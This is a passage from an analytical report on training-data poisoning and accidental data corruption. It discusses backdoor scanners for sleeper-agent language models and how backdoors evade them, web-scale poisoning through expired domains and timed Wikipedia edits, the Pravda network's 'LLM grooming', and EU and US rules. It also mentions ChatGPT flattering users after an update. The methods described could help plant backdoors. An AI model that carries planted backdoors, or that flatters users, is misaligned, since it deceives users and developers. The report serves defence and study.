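An equally general guarantee may not be possible with much less data. If a learner needs *n* examples to do the task at all, *N* examples can supply about *N*/*n* useful models, which limits how many poisoned examples the vote can withstand. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture in its title is true, voting of this kind comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the developer uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. Another approach is to calculate the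 worst attack exactly. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the attacker's choices, the training and the test into one optimisation problem. Its solution gives both the most harmful attack and a limit on the harm any other attack could do, but they have shown this only for small models.

### Records of where data came from

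The data may not show where they came from, so a developer can keep a separate record of their origin. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a system that does this for sound recordings. For each recording, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file or its label changes. It combines these codes in pairs and repeats the process with the results until a single code represents the whole data set. The developer signs that code and can publish it. Before training, the system calculates the code again and stops if it does not match the signed one. Checking one recording in a set of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

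This detects changes made after the signature far more reliably than a filter does, because flipping a single label changes the final code. It also catches accidental damage, such as a faulty disk that corrupts a file. But it can't detect entries that were already false when the developer signed them. If the tenant adds his approvals to the robot's log on Monday and the engineer signs the log on Tuesday, the tenant's approvals will pass every later check, and so will a careless approval made on Monday.

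*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends recording such codes in a public log before training begins, so that nobody can rewrite the data's history later. It adds that a signature on the finished model confirms that a customer has the right file but doesn't show which data shaped the model's behaviour. A fuller record would list the sources, the changes made to the data and the stages of training. If the engineer later discovers one of the tenant's approvals, this record could lead her to the others. It would be less useful for an accident that affected many unrelated sources.

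### Scanning finished models

A company that downloads somebody else's model may have no record of its training data, so researchers have tried to detect backdoors in the model itself. TrojAI, a US-government-funded research programme, worked on this for several years. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme settled on two methods. Weight analysis checks the model's parameters for unusual statistical patterns. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input pattern that produces the attacker's result.

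Trigger inversion is easier for a classifier with ten labels than for a language model, because the developer can search for a trigger for each label in turn. A language model has far too many possible responses to search this way. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses.

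Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a trigger by extracting candidates from the model itself. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and that suitable prompts can make them repeat parts of those examples. The scanner picks out suspicious fragments of the repeated text and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't always have to find the exact phrase.

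Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News reports in *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a 5% false alarm rate, since a scanner with that rate would have about an even chance of flagging none of them. If a company used such a scanner on 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, it would expect about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

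Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is less reliable when the response can take many forms, as insecure code can. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

A phrase similar to the trigger does not always set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method found related phrases about being deployed, but none produced the planted response, so an investigator would have a good clue but not proof.

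Other detectors have performed well on narrow tests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a detector that checks responses for signs of a backdoor. The test used only one backdoored model, and the paper leaves other models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning to detect backdoors. In one experiment, the first version of its test wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, while the original false alarm rate had been measured on models that all used the same training settings. The tool was meant to catch attackers, but this failure was an ordinary case of distributional shift. After the researchers adjusted for the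 overall size of the parameter changes, the test flagged none of the 6 clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. Camouflaging the backdoors did not affect detection, but the researchers did not camouflage the layers where the signal was strongest, which an attacker who had read the paper would probably target first.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how they planted backdoors. Existing detectors are accurate on standard benchmarks, but their success depended on how the backdoor was planted. A detection rate measured on one set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on other attacks.

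Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model worked somewhat better than filters on its training data. They asked the models about their favourite things or had them complete a sentence about loyalty. These audits sometimes exposed the planted preference, but they did worse when it appeared only with a trigger. The researchers recommend combining audits with records of where the data came from. Audits can also expose preferences that nobody planted, so they are useful against accidents too, but the developer would still need the records to tell whether a preference was planted.

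### Trusted examples and independent feedback

Trusted information can help with both problems. Everitt and colleagues had shown that a learner can correct false rewards if enough of its reports come from places that are not corrupt. For a fixed data set, the engineer can check a few entries herself and use them to judge the rest. She might phone some recipients to ask whether they really approved of the robot's route. She would spot a false approval just as easily whether the tenant or a careless member of staff had entered it.

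If one entry in a million is false, someone checking entries at random needs about three million checks for a 95% chance of finding one. This is true whether the false entries are accidental or planted, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents in a huge corpus can deliberately keep the rate that low.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses verified examples more efficiently. It compares each training example with a small verified set and flags those that resemble known poison. Han and colleagues tested it against seven attacks in which every poisoned example has a correct label and looks normal to a person. Verification is especially laborious for such attacks because looking at an example isn't enough. They found that even a handful of known poisoned examples gave the defender a substantial advantage.

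The engineer could use a known fault in the same way to find other entries from a broken terminal, because the terminal will probably keep making the same kind of error until somebody repairs it. But if the tenant learns which of his entries she has found, he can make the next ones different.

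## Incidents in deployed systems

Researchers who poison a model in an experiment know which examples are false, because they made them. After an incident in a deployed system, investigators often have only the bad behaviour as evidence. They have to find out whether anybody meant to cause it and whether the system had learned it.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a teenager. It soon began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. In his statement, which IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes, he added that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse. The evidence of intent is therefore better than in most incidents, although Microsoft had an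 interest in describing the episode as an attack.

It is less clear what the users changed. IBTimes UK also quotes Tay's website, which said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and that the purpose was a more personal experience. So Microsoft advertised some kind of learning from users, but personalisation could mean only that Tay remembered a few facts about each person. According to PC World, Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases it repeated, but Tay could have repeated phrases without learning them.

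The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoning only if Tay learned from it. If Tay repeated an insult because a user told it to, the system did not have to change, and the next user would get the same Tay as before. That would be an attack on the inputs of a finished system. But if Tay later produced the insult for a stranger who did nothing to prompt it, it had probably learned it from an earlier conversation. A screenshot of an offensive post cannot show which happened unless it includes what came before. Microsoft could have compared Tay's parameters and stored memories before and after the attack, but Peter Lee's apology for the company did not include enough information for the public to tell.

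The incident counts as distributional shift under either explanation, because Tay's users behaved differently from those its developers had planned for. If Tay did learn from conversations, people who quoted offensive posts to condemn them could have taught it the same words by accident. Filtering out those words would help whether the teaching was deliberate or accidental. But a coordinated group can look for another weakness as soon as Microsoft fixes the first, a worry PC World raised about any plan to bring Tay back.

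### Pages that change after collection

Unlike Tay's users, who could talk to it directly, an outsider who wants to influence a model trained on web data must first get material into a data set that somebody else compiles. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, demonstrated two ways to do this. They measured what an attacker could have done, but did not poison the public data.

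The first way works because many large image sets are only lists of web addresses with captions. The pictures take up too much storage, or copyright prevents the compilers from sharing them, so each developer downloads them separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put new pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 400 million pictures) or COYO-700M (about 750 million). In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Older sets are generally easier to poison, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some domains expired in that time.

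The buyer controls the pictures but not the captions. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the set) and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Another version, intended to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

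The second way exploits Wikipedia's snapshot schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. Each snapshot copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit each one shortly before its turn. Even if a volunteer then removes the edit, it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles, based on how quickly volunteers undo edits and how precisely the time each article is copied can be predicted. They expect that bans and limits on editing speed would prevent anyone from reaching that figure in practice. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

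#### An accident with the same method

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anybody had already used the first method. They looked for domains that had changed owners and whose pictures had changed since the data set came out. Among domains with more than ten pictures in Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million pictures, they found one. A speculator had bought it and was answering every request for a picture with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, more than 4 million domains had at least one altered picture. The researchers examined a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most alterations, and found nothing malicious.

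The speculator did almost exactly what an attacker would do. He bought an expired domain and replaced the pictures, while the captions in the data set stayed the same. A developer who downloaded the set afterwards would have trained her model on advertisements paired with the captions of the original pictures. But the speculator presumably wanted to sell advertising or the domain, and may never have heard of the data set. Under this report's definitions, his advertisements are accidental corruption, whereas an attacker's pictures at the same addresses would be poisoning. Both are forms of distributional shift, though the shift occurs at an unusual point, after the compilers collect the data and before the developer trains on it.

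Carlini and colleagues recommend storing a hash of each picture when the compilers first collect it. The developer then discards any picture that no longer matches its hash, which removes the speculator's advertisements as reliably as an attacker's pictures. But this also removes a lot of good data. When the researchers downloaded Conceptual Captions again in 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing them.

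A developer worried only about accidents could use a looser comparison that tolerates small changes, keeping the resized pictures and rejecting the advertisements. But an attacker can design a picture that passes this comparison and still does damage. The strict check stops both accidents and attacks, but it discards about 62% of the available pictures, most of which the looser comparison would keep.

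Two proposals for Wikipedia differ in a similar way. One is to snapshot the articles in random order. If this takes 24 hours and volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to spot vandalism, Carlini and colleagues calculate that it would protect 89.5% of articles from a timed edit. It would do little about ordinary vandals, who do not time their edits to the snapshot. The other is to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time, which works against both kinds of vandal. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. An attacker can still choose neglected articles or make changes so subtle that no moderator objects.

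### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that openly republish stories from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Very few people read them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

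Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, the US nonprofit that produced the estimate, infer that the network writes for machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes making chatbots repeat Russian propaganda as the network's "potential intent". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, cites a January 2025 speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The speech shows that somebody had the idea, but NewsGuard says only that the network appears to follow the practice he described. The network's small readership would also fit an operation that exists mainly to impress the people who pay for it.

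#### Two audits

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, and ran the full set four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 responses (5%) supported a false claim. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports a similar result from a test it describes as anecdotal. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims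 and linked to fact-checkers.

The audits differ mainly in what the chatbots did with the network's claims, and less in how often they found its pages. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 responses (12%) linked to a false story on a Pravda site, compared with 34 of 416 (8%) in the later audit by Alyukov and colleagues. Only four of those 34 responses used a Pravda link to support one of the network's claims.

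Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did, and six of the ten chatbots it tested repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no. They also criticise NewsGuard for using prompts meant to get past safety filters, which is fair for some prompts in its third style. Their claim that NewsGuard counted warnings about a claim as repetitions of it seems too strong, because NewsGuard scored debunks separately. However, it counted a claim as repeated if the chatbot only added a caveat urging caution.

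Wording cannot fully explain the difference in results, because NewsGuard also asked the neutral question "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?", and four of the ten chatbots answered yes. The two tests also used different selections of chatbots and ran at different times. Alyukov and colleagues ran theirs in April 2025, the month after NewsGuard published its report. By then, a chatbot that searched for these claims could find NewsGuard's rebuttal.

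#### Attack or missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever exists. None of the 96 responses to their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, cited Pravda. All 34 citations came in responses to the ten narrower questions, which asked about details that mainstream outlets rarely covered. They argue that if grooming had succeeded, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of question.

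One weakness of this argument is that a successful attack could produce the same pattern. The experiments with planted preferences in pretraining text suggested that an attacker also does best where nobody contradicts him. Inventing a story can itself create a void, because reliable outlets will not have covered the story beforehand and may never hear of it afterwards. An example is the claim, used in one of the narrow questions, that the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories in Armenia that develop biological weapons.

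Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does. They would expect a network looking for voids to concentrate on obscure topics, but Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is reasonable evidence against careful targeting. However, a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids anyway, and its owners may be content with that.

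The dispute is a small version of the broader question about poisoning. The lack of reliable coverage explains why a chatbot relied on a page, and the network's purpose may explain why the page was there. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, similarly attributes some chatbot errors to the unintended effects of widely spread stories and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

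If a chatbot's only source on a village election is a local blogger who has honestly misread the results, it will repeat his error by the same process that makes it repeat a planted story. Some remedies would help with both. Alyukov and colleagues recommend warnings on searches with few good results, and more reliable reporting on neglected subjects. One accurate article about the election would probably correct the blogger's error for good, but an article correcting one of the network's stories would not stop it from publishing another the same day. Blocking the network's sites has a similar limit because, as NewsGuard points out, the network keeps adding new ones and takes its stories from outlets that would still be available.

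#### Live search and training

Neither audit shows that any model had learned the network's claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and read the pages they find along with the user's question. Searching does not change the model's parameters, so if a developer blocks a site, the next search will ignore it. One of the chatbots NewsGuard tested cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its report, so it almost certainly found the article by searching. NewsGuard first refers to "retrieved data", which fits this explanation, but later describes grooming as a way to saturate training data.

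The later audit hints that live links to Pravda do not explain all the false answers. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, yet it gave 14 of the 21 false answers, going by the percentages that Alyukov and colleagues report. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on other websites, or made up plausible answers. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, partly because several chatbots supported the same claims, but they did not test the alternatives.

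*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looks for the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. In November 2024, the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. That is very little in an archive that adds about 2 billion items with each release. A few hundred consistent documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, but the Pravda articles make many different claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes another possible route into training data, through Wikipedia articles that link to the network.

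Developers filter Common Crawl before they train on it, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. DFRLab tried to check whether pages had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not been trained as an assistant. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued the text word for word. They could not test the Pravda articles properly, because the model's training data end in December 2023 and the Pravda network published most of its articles later.

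Older propaganda gave mixed results. The archive had at least 17 copies of a January 2023 article about American laboratories in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and the model reproduced the article almost exactly. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model can probably memorise one article repeated many times more easily than thousands of different articles.

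Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, largely failed because its pages load their text with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run, so the archived copies contain no articles. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on the script. The model could complete one about a Chinese television documentary. It also reproduced the telephone numbers of some of the firms, though presumably nobody published those numbers to train a language model.

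DFRLab concludes that training data have "already been compromised". The audit supports this if "compromised" means that propaganda has entered the archive and one model memorised some of it. To confirm a poisoning attack, an investigator would also have to show that somebody placed the material there to change what a model learns. There is some evidence that the Pravda articles were published for that purpose, but none that a model has learned them. There is good evidence that a model learned the RT article, but RT has millions of human readers, which is reason enough to publish it. A model's ability to complete a memorised article also doesn't show that a finished assistant would present the article's claims as true.

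### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with the training of an AI model. Mo and Goh (2024) of Reuters describe an internal memo, cited by a Chinese newspaper, that accused him of deliberately sabotaging his team's training tasks through "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". The incident was rumoured to have caused millions of dollars in losses and affected more than 8,000 graphics processors, but ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated". According to People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage*, the company said the disruption affected one research project but not its main business.

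The amount of damage is uncertain. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) gives a figure of $10 million in its headline. ByteDance sued the intern that November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in compensation, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024). A district court in Beijing accepted the case. These reports date from the start of the lawsuit, so they show what ByteDance alleged but not whether the court agreed.

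If the allegations are true, the intern interfered with code, which is not poisoning in the sense used here, although Vassilev and colleagues' broader definition would include it. None of the three accident problems describes it well either. The closest accident is an ordinary software fault, such as an engineer uploading a broken file that stops everybody's training runs. Code review and limits on who can change shared systems would help against both, but a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, may try to get around them.

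The case is still relevant to poisoning because an insider who can change training code may also be able to change training data. Carlini and colleagues' hashes do not protect against a dishonest dataset compiler, who could add false pictures before recording the hashes. A company also cannot simply keep its most capable people away from important systems. The accused intern was first author of a paper that won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ByteDance had published the paper with Peking University, according to Yicai.

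### Attacks that nobody notices

Public incidents are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because some attacks are easier to notice than others. Tay's posts were public, and a stopped training run is hard to miss, but a backdoor shows no obvious sign until somebody uses the trigger, and perhaps not even then.

Suppose that in one year there are 20 acts of open sabotage and 200 successful backdoors, and that companies discover and report half of the sabotage but only 1% of the backdoors. The public record would show about ten cases of sabotage and two backdoors, with a 13% chance of showing no backdoors, even though they were ten times as common. Searching for attacks directly helps only if the investigator looks for the method the attacker used. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands, so they could not have found an attacker who had owned his website from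 the start.

Some reported attacks may also not have happened, or may not have worked. A company may prefer to blame outsiders for a fault in its own design, and a propagandist may exaggerate his influence. When an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI blamed its own changes to training. That explanation is more believable because it reflects badly on the company, but outsiders still cannot inspect the ratings used in training to check whether anyone manipulated them.

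Reading more of a system's outputs will not settle such questions, because an accidental association and a planted one can produce the same answer. In these four cases, the available evidence of intent comes from company statements, domain registrations, a speech in Moscow and an internal memo. Some sources of training data have better records than others. Wikipedia lists every edit with its exact time, so a developer who finds a false sentence in a snapshot can look up when it was added and how long it lasted. She has some reason to suspect an attack if the sentence was added minutes before the snapshot reached that article, and good reason if the same account did this to forty articles in the order the snapshot reached them.

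## How laws and official guidance divide the duties

A developer who finds a suspicious edit has to act before she knows why someone made it, even though her legal duties may depend on the reason. Governments have begun to write these duties down, mostly putting attacks and mistakes under separate headings. The responsibility test depends on whether the separate headings lead to different work by different people.

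### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places many of its technical duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, education and credit assessment. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*).

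Paragraph 4 deals with "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in a system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans, to make the system as resilient to these problems as possible. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

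Paragraph 5 deals with "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's measures must suit the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The list also covers inputs designed to make a finished model fail and tampering with pre-trained components.

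If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, paragraph 4 would cover the careless member of staff and paragraph 5 would cover the tenant. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarises legal research on the article, makes the same division, matching the Act's "robustness" to noise and shifts in the data and its "cybersecurity" to evasion and poisoning. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also lists robustness tests and cybersecurity tests separately.

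The duties overlap more than the headings suggest. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a source of distributional shift, alongside changes such as a hospital's new X-ray machine. The robot has such a loop because it collects no data about corridors it has stopped using. The tenant's blockages rely on this loop, so a provider who breaks the loop to comply with paragraph 4 also makes the tenant's attack harder.

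Paragraph 5 also leaves unclear whether it covers some attackers. An annotator paid by the provider has permission to change labels, as did the staff member with the approval button. If either does so maliciously, a lawyer could argue about whether that person is "unauthorised" or a "third party". The list of attacks that includes data poisoning does not specify who carries them out, which favours the wider reading that covers insiders. Paragraph 4 avoids this problem because a false label is an error in the system whoever entered it.

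No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Regulators have therefore made no enforcement decisions that show how they will treat a case that could fall under either paragraph.

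The robot itself may fall under different rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide, explains that the amendments take machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery regulation.

### American guidance

The US texts are advice, and they divide the subject in several ways. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks. They acknowledge that design and implementation flaws can cause failures such as inaccuracy without an adversary, but put those flaws out of scope. Amodei and colleagues made much the same choice in reverse when they left attacks out of their accident problems.

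Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that the boundary is natural. They write that resistance to attack may matter for AI safety as well as security, and that the study of attacks neither fully solves the problems of either field nor falls wholly within one of them. They leave the task of connecting defences against attacks with the procedures organisations use for other risks to later work. Their taxonomy is therefore weak evidence for separate duties, and they state at the start that it has no legal force.

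#### Poisoned data and drifting data

The US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom covered both problems in one document, *AI Data Security* (May 2025). *AI Data Security* describes three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, meaning distributional shift in the inputs of a system in use. It connects drift only with the last two stages of a system's life, deployment and operation, whereas malicious changes can matter from data collection onwards.

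Some of the agencies' categories mix deliberate and accidental problems. The category for maliciously modified data also covers missing documentation, unrepresentative samples and accidental duplicates. The supply chain category includes inaccurate data from third parties, whether they supplied it by mistake or on purpose. Some remedies also appear more than once, such as combining several models, which the agencies recommend against both poisoning and drift.

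Even so, they call it "crucial" to distinguish drift from poisoning. Their rule of thumb is that a gradual change in a system's performance is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to be an attack.

This rule can easily mislead. The agencies' own list of causes of drift includes a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change a system's inputs overnight. But a backdoor may cause no visible change in performance until somebody uses the trigger, and a patient attacker can add false entries a few at a time.

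The rule may also give too many false alarms because accidents are so common. Suppose a company sees 100 changes in performance, of which 5 are caused by attacks and 95 by accidents. If 80% of attacks but only 20% of accidents cause abrupt changes, the company will see 4 abrupt changes from attacks and 19 from accidents. An abrupt change raises the chance of an attack from 5% to about 17%, which is good reason to look for an attacker, but an accident is still much more likely.

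Mistaking an attack for drift can do further harm, because engineers usually correct drift by retraining the system on current data. If the tenant has been adding false approvals to the robot's log, the retraining will include them and may make the robot's route worse.

When there are few poisoned examples, the agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber them. That should help against general damage, but the pretraining experiments suggest it would do little against a backdoor. For data collected from the web, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. This would remove most isolated mistakes and make an attack more expensive, but a group that already runs 150 websites, as the Pravda network does, could meet the condition with little extra work.

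#### The National Security Commission's two kinds of failure

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the president in March 2021, separated intentional from unintentional failures. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the commission's recommended practices, takes this division from earlier research, including Microsoft's scheme. Like that scheme, it classes poisoning as an intentional failure and the three accident problems as unintentional ones.

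They trace both kinds of failure to the same features of machine learning, such as its reliance on training data and the way training adjusts a model step by step to improve its performance. They still treat attacks separately for a practical reason. Systems used for national security are likely to face sustained attacks that grow more sophisticated, so the people who run them have to keep up with new methods.

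The division also affects testing. For both intentional and unintentional failures, Horvitz and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which a group deliberately looks for ways to make a system fail. The red team should attack the system creatively and persistently to guard against intentional failures, and test it under a thorough list of likely conditions to guard against unintentional ones. An engineer could list a cleaner's trolley among those conditions, but she would be less likely to think of a tenant who waits for the robot and then rolls his trolley out.

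However, Horvitz and colleagues suggest that an organisation build a shared group to serve many projects, because few people have the necessary skills. They do not ask for two red teams. The commission's scheme therefore supports separate methods more than separate staff.

### A corrupted training set found after release

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and that the high-risk duties already apply. The company trained the software on 200,000 old applications, each with a recruiter's verdict. Two months after release, a customer complains that everyone who took a certain private course ranks near the top. An engineer finds 300 applications in the training set that mention the course. All are marked "excellent", but the recruiters' original notes show that most were rejected. Somebody may have altered the verdicts to promote the course, or a faulty script may have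 misread one supplier's files.

If the engineer assumes a fault, corrects the 300 verdicts and retrains the software that evening, she could overwrite the evidence of an attack. Before changing anything, she should copy the training set, the released model, and the records of who had access to the data and when. Horvitz and colleagues recommend designing systems so that their history can be traced, and say that developers must support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation requires it.

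How much the engineer can find out depends on what the company recorded earlier. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed record of every change to the data. Users can add to this record but not rewrite it, and each revision is signed by the person who made it. If the false verdicts were already in the files when the company first signed them, the engineer should question the supplier. If they came in with a later revision, she can look up who signed it. She can't tell from the record whether that person altered the verdicts on purpose or ran a bad script in good faith, so somebody still has to interview him and read the script.

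Other parts of the agencies' advice could make this harder. The agencies tell developers not to store suspicious data they find when checking a new data set, and to discard any download that does not match its recorded hash. This protects the model, but an investigator would want a copy of the rejected files, kept well away from the training data, to see where they came from and whether the same source had sent more.

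Article 15 does not cover whom the company must tell. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines, according to the security company SOCRadar. Whatever Article 73 requires in this case, the company's customers need to know that the rankings are unreliable. The applicants who lost interviews have the same complaint whether the cause was fraud or a script.

If the script turns out to be the cause, the engineer can stop looking for a culprit, explain the fault to everyone in the company, and check the other files that the script imported. If somebody altered the verdicts on purpose, she has to distrust everything else that person could reach, including data unrelated to the course, and assume that they may try again in another way. She should also limit who learns what she has found, because the culprit may still work there. ByteDance, for example, accused one of its own interns of sabotage.

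If the cause was a mistake, paragraph 5 probably does not apply, because there was no attack. Paragraph 4 may still apply if there was an attack, since planted verdicts are also errors in the system, although a regulator might read the two paragraphs as mutually exclusive. The company does not know which paragraph applies until the investigation is nearly over, so it has to work as if both did.

### One team or two

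The best argument for having a separate team handle attacks is that the work requires different knowledge. An engineer who studies accidental faults has no reason to draw up a threat model or ask which former employees still have passwords. Security staff also have practice handling evidence and keeping investigations quiet. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look strong until somebody seriously tries to break them, so a company needs people whose job is to attack its defences.

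Openness is another reason. Horvitz and colleagues want developers to publish as much documentation as they can, because it helps others find faults and trust the system. But they also warn that exposing audit records can help an adversary understand the algorithm and attack the system. Someone has to decide what to withhold, and that requires an idea of who might read what is published.

The main argument against separate teams is that nobody knows the cause when a problem first appears. If the company sends abrupt changes to its security team and slow ones to its data team, a patient attacker's changes will go to the data team. A faulty script that causes an abrupt change will go to the security team, which may find no intruder and close the case while the data team assumes somebody else is dealing with it, leaving the script running.

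Two teams may also choose conflicting remedies. A security team would probably want a strict filter on unusual applications, because some might be planted. In the hiring software, a strict filter could also remove honest applications from people with unusual careers, which would make the system worse at judging such people. Vassilev and colleagues report that making a system more resistant to attack can reduce its accuracy and fairness, and they recommend measuring these properties together whenever somebody proposes a new defence. That is difficult if each team reports only its own measure.

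In *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025), the law firm Alston & Bird begins its advice by noting that attackers are only one of the dangers to AI systems. It tells companies to update their response plans and have several departments review AI projects together.

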